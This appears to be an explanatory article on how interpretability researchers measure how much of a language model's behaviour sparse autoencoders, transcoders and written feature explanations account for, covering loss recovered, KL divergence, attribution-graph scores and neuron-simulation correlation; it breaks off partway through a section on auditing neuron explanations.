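# Measuring how much of a model's behaviour a feature-based interpretation explains

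## What it means to explain a model's behaviour with features

Mechanistic interpretability is a field of AI research that tries to explain how a neural network produces its outputs by taking apart the numbers it computes along the way. One widely used approach breaks those numbers into "features", patterns that each seem to correspond to one recognisable thing, such as Arabic script or a DNA sequence, and attaches a short description to each. For a language model, this produces a long list of described features. To measure how much of the model's behaviour the list explains, researchers usually replace the internal numbers with the interpretation's version of them while the model runs, and check how much worse the model becomes at predicting text.

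### Prediction and loss

A language model takes text and gives a probability to every token (a word or a piece of a word) that might come next. In a figure in *Speech and Language Processing* (Jurafsky and Martin, 2026), a model given "So long and thanks for" gives probability 0.44 to "all", 0.33 to "the", 0.15 to "your" and 0.08 to "that".

Cross-entropy loss scores such a prediction by taking the negative natural logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the actual next token. If the text continues with "all", the loss is −ln 0.44, or about 0.82, and if it continues with "that", the loss is −ln 0.08, or about 2.53. Losses computed with the natural logarithm are measured in nats. A model that put probability 1 on every correct token would have a loss of zero, and training lowers the average loss over a huge body of text.

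Differences in loss correspond to ratios of probabilities, so halving the probability of the right token always raises the loss by ln 2, about 0.69 nats, whether the probability falls from 0.44 to 0.22 or from 0.02 to 0.01. The loss depends only on the probability of the token that actually came next. If that token is "all", a change that swaps the probabilities of "the" and "that" leaves the loss unchanged, although the model's output has changed quite a lot. Researchers who care about the whole output use KL divergence instead, which measures how far the altered model's probabilities are from the original model's.

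### Activations, layers and neurons

Most large language models today are transformers, which turn each token into a vector (a list of numbers) and pass it through a stack of layers. A standard layer has an attention part, which moves information between tokens, and a multilayer perceptron, or MLP, which works on each token separately. Both parts add their output to the vector, so the vector is a running sum, which researchers call the residual stream. The model computes its next-token probabilities from the final sum. Shi, Li and colleagues (2026) point out in *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* that a direction one layer writes into the stream stays there until a later layer adds something that cancels it.

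An activation is the vector that the model computes for a token at a chosen point. The point can be in the residual stream or inside an MLP, where each number in the vector is the output of one neuron.

Most neurons are "polysemantic", meaning that they respond to more than one kind of input, which makes them inconvenient units for explaining a model's behaviour. In *Towards Monosemanticity*, a study from the AI company Anthropic, Bricken, Templeton and colleagues (2023) examined a small transformer with a single layer and 512 MLP neurons. They found one neuron that responds to academic citations, English dialogue, web requests and Korean text. In a well-known vision model, a single neuron responds to the faces of cats and the fronts of cars.

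The leading explanation is superposition: the network represents more features than it has neurons, and gives each feature its own combination of neurons. This can work because most features are absent most of the time. Shi and colleagues give a small example in which three feature directions lie in a plane, 120 degrees apart. If one feature is active with strength t, reading along the three directions gives t, −t/2 and −t/2, and setting the negative values to zero recovers the feature strengths exactly. But if all three are active at equal strength, the directions sum to zero, and the input has the same representation as one with no active features. The arrangement is therefore useful only when features rarely interfere in this way.

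Superposition is one source of the problem, and training on cross-entropy loss can be another, because it can reward polysemantic neurons directly. Bricken and colleagues describe a toy model with one neuron, which is either on or off, and four equally common situations A, B, C and D, each followed by its own token. If the neuron is on only in situation A, the model predicts A's token perfectly and assigns equal probability to the other three tokens the rest of the time, for an average loss of ¾ ln 3, about 0.82 nats. If the neuron is on in both A and B, the model always splits its probability between two tokens, and the loss is ln 2, about 0.69 nats. The model therefore does better when its neuron mixes two unrelated situations. Because of this, reading a network neuron by neuron seems unlikely to work well, however the network is built.

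### Sparse autoencoders

If neurons are the wrong unit, one can look for better ones. A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a small separate network that rewrites an activation as a sum of a few features drawn from a large learned set, its dictionary. The rewriting has this form:

x ≈ b + Σ f_i(x) d_i

Here x is the activation for one token, a vector of 512 numbers in the model that Bricken and colleagues studied. Each d_i is the direction of feature i, a vector with as many entries as x and a length of one, and it is the same for every token. The strength f_i(x) is a number that measures how active feature i is on this token. It is never negative and is usually zero. The vector b is a fixed offset. The sum runs over every feature in the dictionary, but only the few active ones contribute.

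The SAE does this in two steps. The encoder subtracts the offset from x, multiplies the result by a learned matrix, adds a learned bias to each entry and sets every negative value to zero, which gives the strengths. The decoder then multiplies each direction by its strength, sums the results and adds the offset back to produce the reconstruction. The training loss has one term that penalises the squared distance between x and the reconstruction, and another that penalises the total strength of the features, which keeps the number of active features low. Later designs often control this number more directly, for instance by keeping only the largest strengths on each token.

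Bricken and colleagues trained their SAEs on 8 billion activations, with dictionaries ranging from 512 to 131,072 features. They focused mostly on one with 4,096 features, or eight for every neuron.

It is easy to read too much into the word "feature". The researcher picks the size of the dictionary, and nothing in the training guarantees that the fitted directions are the ones the model uses. For this reason, Shi and colleagues call the fitted units "latents" and keep "feature" for whatever the model really represents. Calling the fitted units "features" is still common, and it is tolerable because we can test whether they are real. A standard SAE is trained only on the activations, with no information about what the rest of the model does with them, so a feature's effect on the model's output is independent evidence about whether it is real.

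### Explanations, and two places to lose information

An explanation of a feature is a short description of when the feature is active. A person or another language model writes it, typically after looking at passages that activate the feature.

Bricken and colleagues label one feature as Arabic script. Arabic script makes up 0.13% of the model's training tokens but 81% of the tokens on which this feature is active. That share rises to 98% where the feature's strength is above 5 and falls to 25% where it is barely active. The feature is also inactive on some instances of the Arabic prefix "al-", where a different Arabic feature is active. Although "active on Arabic script" is a good explanation, somebody who had only those words would predict activity where there is none, miss some that is there, and not know how strong the feature should be on a given token.

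An interpretation can lose information when it breaks an activation into features, because the reconstruction leaves out whatever the dictionary fails to capture, and it can lose more when it describes those features in words. The two losses are independent. The model's own neurons form a dictionary with perfect reconstruction, since every activation is a sum of neuron outputs, but their descriptions would be very poor. A dictionary of five features for five alphabets might have nearly perfect descriptions but leave almost the whole activation unexplained.

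An explanation of when a feature is active doesn't necessarily describe what the feature does. To find that out, one has to intervene on the model. *Getting Monosemantic About Monosemanticity*, a 2026 paper on what it means for a unit to have a single meaning, distinguishes having a short description from playing a single causal role in the computation, and argues that a unit can pass one test and fail another.

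### Splicing and ablation

A forward pass is one run of the model from input text to output probabilities. Splicing means interrupting that run at a chosen layer, replacing the real activation with another vector, and running the remaining layers on the replacement. The rise in loss shows how much the replacement worsened the model's predictions. A small numerical difference between the two vectors can cause a large rise in loss, and vice versa.

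Ablation removes a component's contribution by setting it to zero, to its average over many inputs, or to its value on another input. Researchers can ablate a whole layer or a single feature. To remove a single feature, they subtract f_i(x) d_i from the activation and leave the rest unchanged. When Bricken and colleagues removed the Arabic feature this way on a short passage, the model got worse at predicting the tokens in Arabic script and slightly better at predicting a full stop. This is decent evidence that the model uses the feature roughly as its label suggests.

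Splicing and ablation together measure how well an interpretation preserves the model's behaviour. Splicing in the reconstruction shows how much performance is lost in going from activations to features. Splicing in activations predicted from the written explanations shows the combined loss from that step and from putting the features into words. Ablating the layer altogether shows the loss with no interpretation in place, which provides a baseline for the other two measurements.

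### The question as Anthropic posed it

*Towards Monosemanticity* (October 2023) has a section titled "How much of the model does our interpretation explain?" Bricken and colleagues introduce this as the question they are "least able to answer", and they give three versions of it: what share of the MLP layer's contribution to the loss they have made interpretable, how much of the model's behaviour they can understand, and, if there is some discrete set of "true features", what fraction of them they have found. An interpretation could do well on any one of these and badly on the others.

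The loss-based version is the easiest to define precisely. It measures what share of the rise in loss caused by removing the layer is prevented by the features. The paper reports 79% for its main dictionary, but advises readers to treat that figure with considerable caution.

Average loss mostly reflects common text, so it can barely change when an interpretation gets a particular behaviour wrong. Suppose an interpretation got everything about Arabic wrong, which raised the loss on every token in Arabic script by 2 nats. These are 0.13% of tokens, so the average loss would rise by only 0.0026 nats. The score would still be excellent, but a researcher couldn't use it to judge how well the interpretation explains the model's handling of Arabic. The same is true of any behaviour that is rare in ordinary text, and rare behaviours may well be the ones a researcher cares about most.

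Explanation can also be measured as the fraction of a model's features that have been explained, which could differ greatly from the fraction of the loss explained. Bricken and colleagues expect a long tail, in which each further slice of the loss takes more features to explain than the one before. If a hypothetical model had a million features, and each one's contribution to the loss were proportional to one over its rank, the top thousand would account for about 52% of the total contribution while making up 0.1% of the features.

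It also isn't clear that there is a fixed number of true features to find. The dictionary with 512 features has one feature for base64, a way of writing binary data as letters and digits. The dictionary with 4,096 has three, and the one with 16,384 has many more. "Towards Monosemanticity" conjectures that there is an ideal set of features, which small dictionaries summarize coarsely, but concedes that on some theories of superposition the "correct number of features" may not be a well-posed idea. If so, the fraction of true features found has no definite value.

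Only the loss version came with a procedure for measuring it, and even that procedure doesn't test the descriptions of the features, since a reconstruction can score well with features that nobody has described. The paper suggests including the descriptions by replacing activations with ones predicted from explanations, but by its estimate, doing this naively would cost more than $12,000 for a single passage. It ends by calling for better definitions of what to measure and cheaper ways to compute it.

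There are three views on what to score. The first is to score the features' reconstruction of the model's activations, by splicing it into the model and measuring how much of the damage from an ablation it avoids. The second is to score the written explanations, by splicing in activations predicted from the words alone, since the words are what a person understands. The third is to score features one at a time, by defining how much each contributes to lowering the loss and measuring how much of that contribution the interpretation recovers.

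## Scoring features by the loss their reconstruction recovers

If a dictionary of features captures everything in a layer that the rest of the model uses, the model should predict text as well from the reconstruction as from the real activation. Researchers who score interpretations by loss rely on the converse, that a dictionary explains a layer to the extent that the model still predicts text well when the reconstruction replaces the activation. The test doesn't depend on anyone's opinion of what makes a good feature, and it is fairly easy to run, since it needs only the model, some text and a trained dictionary.

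### Three forward passes

The calculation takes three forward passes over the same text. The first leaves the model alone and gives its ordinary loss, L_original. The second splices in the reconstruction at the chosen layer, on every token, and gives L_reconstructed. The third ablates the activation instead, usually by setting it to zero, and gives L_ablated. The score combines the three losses:

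loss recovered = 1 − (L_reconstructed − L_original) / (L_ablated − L_original)

The score is one minus the ratio of two increases in the model's loss. The numerator is the increase when the SAE's reconstruction replaces the activation, and the denominator is the increase when zeros replace it. An SAE that always outputs zeros therefore scores 0%, and one that reconstructs activations perfectly scores 100%. The score also depends on which kind of ablation sets the 0% point, and researchers disagree about which kind to use.

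Rajamanoharan, Conmy and colleagues (2024) report in *Improving Sparse Decomposition of Language Model Activations with Gated Sparse Autoencoders* that Gemma-7B, a Google language model with about 7 billion parameters, had a loss of 2.5426 nats. Setting the output of its layer-20 MLP to zero raised the loss to 2.6881, an increase of 0.1455. If splicing in an SAE's reconstruction at the same place gave a loss of 2.5717, the increase would be 0.0291 nats, a fifth of the increase from the ablation, so the SAE would have recovered 80% of the loss.

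Some papers write the formula as (L_ablated − L_reconstructed) / (L_ablated − L_original), which is algebraically equivalent. Mendoza-Smith (2026), in *Expander Sparse Autoencoders*, uses this form to test how far a dictionary can be compressed. In a standard SAE, every entry of every feature direction is learned. Mendoza-Smith allowed each direction only a few non-zero entries. With seven per direction, an SAE for Qwen2.5-3B needed 293 times fewer learned numbers in its decoder and recovered 84% as much of the loss as the standard SAE. If the standard SAE had recovered 95% of the loss, for example, the compressed one would have recovered about 80%.

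An SAE can get a high score by activating many features. Rajamanoharan and colleagues found that loss recovered approached 100% for both SAE designs they tested as the number of active features per token grew. Researchers therefore report the score with L0, the average number of features active on a token, and compare dictionaries at equal L0. The study's new design, the "gated" SAE, computes whether a feature is active separately from how strong it is. In a one-layer model, Pythia-2.8B and Gemma-7B, gated SAEs needed about half as many active features as standard ones for a similar score.

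The same study had people rate features from both designs without knowing which design each feature came from. On a scale from 0 (not interpretable) to 2 (interpretable), the gated features scored 0.13 higher on average, with a confidence interval from 0 to 0.26. So an SAE can do clearly better on loss recovered at a given sparsity while its features are about as interpretable as those from the other design.

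### The figures for a one-layer model

Bricken and colleagues reported that their 4,096-feature dictionary recovered 79% of the loss, measured against setting the MLP activations to zero. The reconstruction therefore raised the loss 21% as much as the ablation did. Their largest dictionary, with 131,072 features, recovered 94.5%. Using 32 times as many features thus cut the unrecovered share from 21% to 5.5%, a factor of a little under four. If the same rate held for larger dictionaries, which two data points can't establish, cutting that share to about 1.4% would take another 32-fold increase, to more than 4 million features for a model with 512 neurons. Weakening the training penalty on feature strengths can also raise the score, but then more features are active on each token.

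Besides the long tail of features behind the last few percent, Bricken and colleagues have two worries about the 79%. They don't believe their features are completely monosemantic, since some may mix meanings when weakly active, and they don't think every feature has a clean interpretation. In support of the figure, they cite their experiments on single features, such as ablating the Arabic feature. Forcing that feature to a high value also makes the model produce Arabic text. They take these results as a sign that the 79% measures something real. That seems right for the few features they tested this way. Knowing how much of the overall score comes from having learned good features would also require a control, such as a dictionary of random directions.

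The model was also a favourable case because its only MLP sits just before the output, so there are no later layers in which a reconstruction error could grow. Its features also have a nearly linear effect on the logits, the raw scores the model converts into probabilities.

### Accuracy and preserved behaviour

Loss recovered measures how accurate the model remains, which isn't quite the same as how much of its behaviour survives. In the "So long and thanks for" example, a reconstruction that swapped the probabilities of "the" (0.33) and "that" (0.08) would look perfect by the loss if the next token was "all". KL divergence registers the change. With P for the original model's probabilities and Q for the altered model's, it is

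KL(P‖Q) = Σ P(token) × ln [P(token) / Q(token)]

where the sum runs over every token in the vocabulary. For the swap it comes to 0.25 × ln(0.33/0.08), or about 0.35 nats. One can turn this into a percentage in the same way as before:

KL recovered = 1 − KL(P‖Q_reconstructed) / KL(P‖Q_ablated)

There is no term for the original model, because its divergence from itself is zero.

The rise in loss and the KL divergence both average ln(P/Q), where P is the model's original probability for a token and Q is its probability with the reconstruction in place. The rise in loss averages over the tokens that actually come next in the text, while KL divergence averages over all possible tokens, weighted by P. The two averages would agree if the text followed the model's probabilities exactly, but they differ where the model is wrong. For example, if the model gives high probability to a token that doesn't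 come next, and the reconstruction shifts some of that probability to the token that does, the loss falls. This improves the reconstruction's score even though the model's output has changed.

At one attention layer of Gemma-7B, Rajamanoharan and colleagues got a loss recovered above 100%. They found that their text differed from Google's training text, and that replacing this layer's activation with its average lowered the loss. A KL score can't exceed 100%, since KL divergence is never negative. The KL version therefore seems the better choice for anyone who wants to explain a particular model, including its mistakes. Loss is still useful for separating changes that hurt the model's predictions from changes that don't.

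### Why squared error is not enough

An SAE's training already minimises the squared distance between the activation and the reconstruction, so measuring squared error takes no extra work. But squared error weights every direction in activation space equally, even though some directions affect the model's later layers more than others. A small error in a direction that affects them strongly can do more harm than a large one in a direction that barely affects them.

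Wes Gurnee tested this in 2024 on GPT-2 small, an early OpenAI language model. For each activation, Gurnee drew a random vector at the same distance from it as the SAE's reconstruction, so that the two replacements had identical squared error. He then spliced each one into the model and compared the next-token probabilities with the original ones. Over 2 million tokens, the SAE's reconstruction of the residual stream changed the output 2.2 to 4.5 times as much as the random vector did, depending on the layer, as measured by KL divergence. It also raised the loss 2 to 4 times as much. For SAEs trained on attention outputs, the ratio was lower, between 0.9 and 1.7.

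Gurnee ruled out two benign explanations for the gap. One was shrinkage, the tendency of SAEs with a penalty on feature strengths to make their reconstructions too short. The other was that SAE errors on neighbouring tokens might add up while random errors cancel, but when he replaced the activation of just one token, the reconstruction still typically did more than twice as much damage at that token as a random vector. The gap varied a lot between activations. When he compared individual reconstructions with 500 random vectors each, many were about as harmful as the typical random vector and many were far more harmful.

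So an SAE's errors are systematic. *Decomposing the Dark Matter of Sparse Autoencoders* (2024), which cites Gurnee's result, also finds that a linear function of the original activation can predict about half of the error vector and over 90% of its length. This would be impossible if the errors were noise. The paper also reports that larger SAEs mostly fail on the same contexts as smaller ones.

The comparison favours the random vector. An activation has hundreds or thousands of dimensions, and a random direction may fall mostly in dimensions that the model hardly uses. An SAE's error is more likely to lie in the dimensions the model does use, because the SAE is trained to copy real activations. Gurnee's factor of 2 to 4.5 is therefore weak evidence that SAEs work badly. It is much better evidence against using squared error as a score, because it shows that two replacements with the same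 squared error can differ severalfold in their effect on the model.

Rescaling the squared error doesn't necessarily help. R², often quoted as the share of variance explained, is one minus the ratio of the squared error to the variance of the activations, so it rises when the activations vary more, even if the squared error stays the same. *Your SAE looks solved. Your model disagrees* (2026), one researcher's log of experiments, reports that this inflates R² in the middle layers of larger models at fixed sparsity, while splicing in the reconstruction preserves the model's behaviour less well. The researcher doesn't claim this is a general law, but recommends judging an SAE first by its effect on the loss.

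*Turn-Averaged SAEs for Feature Discovery and Long-Context Attribution* (2026) gives a small example of the same mismatch. It tests a "nested" SAE designed to trace influence between whole turns of a conversation. Its normalised squared error on single tokens was slightly higher than an ordinary SAE's (0.167 against 0.162), but its features accounted for more of the model's computation between turns than ordinary SAE features averaged over each turn afterwards.

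### Replacing every MLP at once

All of these tests replace the activation at one point with its reconstruction and run the rest of the model as usual. A high score shows that the features are good enough when the rest of the model is intact. Explaining the whole model also requires reconstructions at different points to work together.

Replacing several MLPs at once compounds their errors. The first replacement's output differs a little from the original's, so the next layer receives an input that the original model wouldn't have produced. The dictionary at that layer was trained on the original model's activations, so this input is unlike its training data. It adds its own error, which makes the following layer's input even less familiar. Even without this effect, small failure rates add up. If replacing any single MLP left the model's top prediction unchanged 96% of the time, and the failures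 were independent, replacing 17 of them would leave it unchanged only about 50% of the time.

Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues at Anthropic also found a rate of about 50% in *Circuit Tracing* (2025). They replaced all 17 MLPs of a small 18-layer language model and checked how often the altered model's most likely next token matched the original's. To exclude easy cases, they used only tokens that the original model predicted correctly with less than 80% confidence. The rate might well be higher on all text, since near-certain predictions should be harder to overturn. Matching the top token is also a cruder test than loss or KL divergence, because a tiny shift in probabilities can change the top token when two are nearly tied, while a large shift can leave it unchanged when it is far ahead.

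In place of the MLPs they used a cross-layer transcoder. An SAE takes an activation and rebuilds the same activation. A transcoder takes what goes into an MLP and predicts what comes out, so it can stand in for the MLP's computation. In the cross-layer version, a feature reads from the residual stream at one layer and can write to the MLP outputs of that layer and every later one. The feature strengths at layer ℓ are

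a^ℓ = JumpReLU(W_enc^ℓ x^ℓ)

where x^ℓ is the residual stream at that layer, W_enc^ℓ is a learned matrix, and JumpReLU sets every value below a threshold to zero. The predicted output of the MLP at layer ℓ adds up contributions from the features of that layer and all earlier ones:

ŷ^ℓ = W_dec^(1→ℓ) a^1 + W_dec^(2→ℓ) a^2 + … + W_dec^(ℓ→ℓ) a^ℓ

Training minimises the squared difference between ŷ^ℓ and the real MLP output, summed over layers, plus a penalty that limits how many features are active. The largest transcoder for the 18-layer model had 10 million features, with an average of 88 active per token, and a normalised reconstruction error of about 11.5%. A 30-million-feature transcoder for Claude 3.5 Haiku, then a commercial Anthropic model, had an average of 235 active features per token and an error of 21.7%.

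Ameisen and colleagues call the model with its MLPs replaced by a transcoder a replacement model. Its match with the original improved as the transcoder grew. The match was also better than with ordinary per-layer transcoders, whose features write only to their own layer, or with the model's own neurons after zeroing the weaker ones. The replacement model still uses the original attention components, so even a perfect match would not explain how the model selects which earlier tokens to draw on.

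### Error terms and the two graph scores

A model that gets half of these predictions wrong is not much use for explaining a particular output. Ameisen and colleagues therefore build a second version for each prompt they study, the local replacement model. At every layer and token, they add back an error term, which is the difference between the real MLP output and the transcoder's prediction. They also freeze the attention patterns and the normalisation scaling factors at the values the original model computed. By construction, the local replacement model's output on that prompt exactly matches the original's. Its loss recovered would always be 100%, so loss can't measure how good the features are. The relevant measure is instead how much the error terms contribute to the output.

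Researchers draw an attribution graph whose nodes are the active features, the prompt tokens, the error terms and the output logits. The weight of each edge is the source node's activation times its linear effect on the target node. Error nodes have outgoing edges but no incoming ones, so a researcher tracing the output back through the graph cannot trace past them.

The next step turns the weights into shares of influence. They take the absolute value of each weight and rescale the edges into each node so that they sum to 1. If A is the resulting table of weights, the total influence of one node on another along paths of every length is an entry of

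B = A + A² + A³ + … = (I − A)⁻¹ − I

where I is the identity matrix. Two scores come out of this. *Cross-Layer TopK* (2026), a paper on transcoder design, states both definitions. The completeness score takes each node's share of incoming influence that doesn't come from error nodes, and averages it over nodes, with more weight for the nodes that matter more to the output:

completeness = Σ w_t (1 − e_t) / Σ w_t

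Here e_t is the share of node t's input that comes from error nodes, and w_t is the node's influence on the output. The replacement score is the share of influence on the output that runs from the prompt's tokens through features alone. Since error nodes have no inputs, this score equals the token nodes' total influence on the output, which one can read from B.

The replacement score equals the probability that a random walk backwards from the output ends at a token of the prompt rather than at an error node. At each step, the walk chooses an incoming edge with probability equal to the edge's rescaled weight. Completeness is roughly the chance that a single step avoids the error nodes. The gap between the two scores is another form of compounding error. If every step avoids the error nodes with probability 0.9, completeness is 0.9 however long the paths are, but the replacement score is 0.81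 for paths of two steps and 0.59 for paths of five.

The published numbers fit this picture. On one example prompt, a cross-layer transcoder with 10 million features had a completeness of 0.80 and a replacement score of 0.61. Per-layer transcoders with the same total number of features had a similar completeness, 0.78, but a replacement score of only 0.37. This is probably because their paths are longer, since a per-layer transcoder often needs a chain of similar features, one in each layer, to carry what a single cross-layer feature can carry alone. On another prompt, Ameisen and colleagues measured average path lengths of 2.3 steps for the cross-layer version and 3.7 for the per-layer one. Raising 0.80 to the power 2.3 gives 0.60, and raising 0.78 to the power 3.7 gives 0.40, both close to the replacement scores. The path lengths and the scores come from different prompts, however, so the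 close match may be partly coincidental.

Cross-layer features give shorter paths, but the original model may do in several steps what the transcoder does in one. For the prompt "Zagreb:Croatia::Copenhagen:", the per-layer graph has a path of seven consecutive Copenhagen features, and the cross-layer graph collapses them all into layer-1 features. If the original model builds up "Copenhagen" gradually, the cross-layer graph describes that process less accurately, even though it scores higher.

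The whole graph is also far too big to read, so Ameisen and colleagues prune it and count whatever they remove as error. For a prompt about an acronym, completeness was 0.87 with 236 nodes, 0.70 with the 55 nodes left by their default setting, and 0.58 with 27 nodes. The graph a person reads therefore scores considerably lower than the full graph.

On unusual prompts, errors can dominate the graph. In one case, Claude 3.5 Haiku refused a scrambled-spelling request for malware, and almost all the nodes on the scrambled words were error nodes, so nobody could trace the cause of the refusal from the graph. A safety researcher would particularly want an explanation of a case like this, but an average over ordinary text gives little warning that the explanation is missing.

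Neither score covers attention, so a graph could score 1.0 and still leave out how attention contributed to the answer. When Haiku is asked in what year the Second World War ended, with 1945 as option B, it answers "B", and the graph attributes this answer to a feature that is active on the correct option. The graph doesn't show how the model worked out that 1945 was correct, because that happened through attention patterns that the method takes as given.

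The local replacement model matches the original exactly on the unaltered prompt, but errors compound again once anything is changed. Ameisen and colleagues made the same change to the internal state of both models and compared the effects. One layer later, the effects had a cosine similarity of about 0.8 (identical directions would give 1) and a normalised squared error of about 0.4. The disagreement grew markedly from layer to layer. Predictions about single pairs of features were more accurate. Over 20 prompts, the influence of one feature on another in the graph had a rank correlation of 0.72 with the measured effect of removing the first.

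### Whole-model scores in 2026

Several groups have since computed these scores on openly available models. *CLT-Forge* (2026), a software library for training cross-layer transcoders, reports a replacement score of about 0.8 and a completeness of about 0.95 on both GPT-2 and Llama-3.2-1B, a small model from Meta. Both scores are higher than those from Anthropic's example prompt, but the models and prompts differ, and errors have less opportunity to compound in a model with fewer layers.

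*Cross-Layer TopK* compares transcoder designs under the same conditions, which makes its numbers easier to interpret. When each layer had its own fixed quota of active features, for a total of 360 per token, the replacement score was 0.577 and completeness was 0.894. Letting the layers share the 360 flexibly raised the scores to 0.617 and 0.902. Replacement rose by four percentage points and completeness by less than one, as one would expect if small improvements at each step multiply along a path. Even with sharing, almost 40% of the influence on the output started at error nodes.

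Researchers compute these scores by putting the errors back in and then apportioning the influence, so none of them is a percentage of loss. A replacement score of 0.6, for example, doesn't mean that the model would recover 60% of its loss without the errors. The top-token match is the harsher test because a single bad error anywhere can change the answer.

Like loss recovered, the scores also have the weakness that a model's own neurons can get a perfect score. A graph made of all the neurons has no error nodes, so its replacement score is 1.0. *Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders* (2026) therefore kept only the strongest neurons and compared them with transcoders at equal numbers of active units, on 30 prompts. In the practical range of 10 to 100 active units, transcoders from Gemma Scope, a public collection for Google's Gemma models, had higher replacement scores than the neurons.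 TopK transcoders, which keep a fixed number of the strongest features, did not.

Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, make a stronger case for neurons, on a narrower task. They looked for the smallest set of units that lets Llama 3.1 8B choose between singular and plural verbs, as in "The parents are". Their score, which they call faithfulness, has the same shape as loss recovered:

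faithfulness = (m_circuit − m_ablated) / (m_original − m_ablated)

Here m is the difference between the logits of the right and wrong verb forms, m_circuit is its value when everything outside the chosen set is fixed at its average value, and m_ablated is its value when every unit is. About 200 MLP neurons were enough for a score close to 1, and with a good method for choosing the units, neurons did as well as SAE features for a set of the same size. Neurons also need no error terms or extra training. One grammatical task is weak evidence about the rest of what a model does, and a small set of neurons isn't necessarily easy to describe in words. Even so, the result means that a high score counts in favour of a dictionary only if the neurons score lower with the same number of units active.

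## Scoring written explanations by putting their predictions into the model

Loss recovered doesn't depend on the written descriptions of features, which is a serious gap for researchers who want an interpretation that people can understand. If someone shuffled the descriptions in a dictionary, so that the Arabic feature was labelled "DNA sequences", loss recovered would stay the same, because the reconstruction uses strengths that the encoder computes exactly, from a learned matrix that nobody has understood. Researchers can instead predict the strengths from the written explanations, put those predictions into the model in place of the encoder's values, and measure how well the model performs.

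Researchers at OpenAI tried this on single neurons in May 2023, five months before "Towards Monosemanticity" came out.

### Explaining and simulating a neuron

In *Language models can explain neurons in language models* (2023), Bills, Cammarata and colleagues had GPT-4 explain about 300,000 neurons of GPT-2 XL, an older OpenAI model with 1.5 billion parameters. They first ran GPT-2 XL over 50,000 passages and picked out those on which a given neuron was most active (Atkinson and Feucht, *Automated Interpretability*, 2024). GPT-4 read these passages and the neuron's activations, then wrote a short explanation. GPT-4 also acted as the simulator. It received only the explanation and some new text, and predicted the neuron's activation on each token, on a scale from 0 to 10.

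The score is the Pearson correlation between the predicted activations s and the true activations a, with the sums running over tokens:

ρ = Σ (s − s̄)(a − ā) / √[Σ (s − s̄)² × Σ (a − ā)²]

Here s̄ and ā are the averages. A perfect set of predictions scores 1, and predictions unrelated to the neuron score about 0. Doubling every prediction leaves ρ unchanged, so the simulator only has to get the pattern right, not the size. *NeuronScope* (2026), a system for explaining polysemantic neurons, still scores its explanations by this correlation.

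In the first results, only about 1,700 neurons, or 0.6%, had explanations that scored 0.8 or more. *Language models can explain neurons in language models*, OpenAI's summary of the work, says that the "vast majority" scored badly. Scores fell in later layers, and fell sharply when the researchers explained larger models.

Low scores are partly due to the neurons themselves, since a polysemantic neuron may have no short explanation. Bills and colleagues tested this by searching for better directions in activation space. They started with a random direction, explained it, adjusted the direction to fit the simulator's predictions more closely, and repeated the process. In one layer, the resulting directions had an average score of 0.718, compared with 0.147 for the layer's neurons. But this procedure selects directions that are easy to describe and does not check whether later layers use them.

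### Ablation scoring

To bring the model's behaviour into the score, Bills and colleagues put the simulated activations into the running model. They compared the resulting output with the original using the Jensen–Shannon divergence, a symmetric relative of KL divergence that measures how far each of two distributions is from their average:

JSD(P, Q) = ½ KL(P‖M) + ½ KL(Q‖M), where M = ½ (P + Q)

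The ablation score is then

ablation score = 1 − average JSD(m_simulated, m_original) / average JSD(m_mean, m_original)

where m_original is the unaltered model's output distribution at a token, m_simulated is the output when the simulator's predictions replace the neuron's activations, and m_mean is the output when the neuron's average activation replaces them on every token. The averages run over tokens and passages. The formula has the same shape as loss recovered, but the baseline is the neuron's mean rather than zero. This is a sensible choice for scoring words. Somebody with no idea when a neuron is active could do no better than guess its average every time, and that guess scores 0.

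The simulator's predictions need rescaling before they are spliced into the model, because the result depends on their size, whereas a correlation score doesn't. Bills and colleagues computed the scale from the correlation between predicted and true activations.

Atkinson and Feucht call ablation scoring the "gold standard" of the two methods. It also took a lot of computation, so Bills and colleagues relied mostly on correlation, which they found to be a reasonable proxy. The two scores can still differ considerably in value. If the rescaling is the best linear fit, predictions with correlation ρ leave a fraction 1 − ρ² of the neuron's variance unexplained, while guessing the mean leaves all of it unexplained. For small changes, the divergence grows roughly with the square of the error, so the ablation score should be about ρ². A correlation of 0.8 would then give an ablation score of about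 0.64, and a correlation of 0.3 only 0.09. This is a rough rule, because errors matter more on some tokens than on others, but it helps explain why most of the explanations had ablation scores near zero on random test text.

### What a high correlation can hide

Correlation compares predicted activations with actual ones without intervening on the model, so an explanation can score 1 for a neuron that has no effect on the output. Researchers who study this problem distinguish information that a model encodes from information that it uses.

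A correlation also depends on the choice of test text. Most neurons are rarely strongly active, so a small random sample contains few examples of strong activation. Bills and colleagues therefore also reported "top-and-random" scores, which mix the passages that activate the neuron most with random ones. *Rigorously Assessing Natural Language Explanations of Neurons* (Huang, Geiger and colleagues, 2023) shows how a bad explanation can get a perfect score on such a test. Suppose a neuron is active only on "2000", but its explanation is "the years 2000 and 2001", which is wrong about one of the two years it covers. The test uses five passages with the highest activations and five random ones. The mistake can lower the score only if one of the random passages contains "2001". If one passage in a thousand does, the chance of this is 1 − 0.999⁵, or about 0.5%.

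This kind of sampling mostly favours explanations that are too broad. EleutherAI, a non-profit research group, gives the example of a feature that is active on "stop" only after "don't" or "won't". The explanation "the word 'stop'" covers every case where the feature is active, but also many where it isn't. If most of the test passages come from the top activations, almost every "stop" in them will follow "don't" or "won't", and the explanation will look right.

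The problem is more with the sampling than with correlation itself. *Evaluating Neuron Explanations* (2025) tests 18 metrics by deleting some of a concept's correct labels or adding extra ones, and checking whether the score falls as it should. Pearson correlation and four other metrics, including the F1 score, pass. Top-and-random sampling fails, as does any metric that uses only highly activating inputs.

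Testing on the top activations also leaves out most of what a neuron does, at least in vision models. *Linear Explanations for Individual Neurons* (Oikarinen and Weng, 2024) set each neuron of ResNet-50, an image classifier, to zero in turn and measured how the classifier's accuracy and loss changed on each image. The 0.2% of images that activated a neuron most accounted for only 1.5% of the neuron's total effect. The top 10% accounted for 31%, and the top half for 77%. The effects of SAE features may well be more concentrated in their top activations, because the features are exactly zero on most tokens and setting them to zero there changes nothing.

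### An audit of the best-scored neurons

Huang and colleagues randomly sampled 300 of the 1,700 neurons whose explanations scored at least 0.8. They treated each explanation as a claim that the neuron is active on the text the explanation describes and on no other text.

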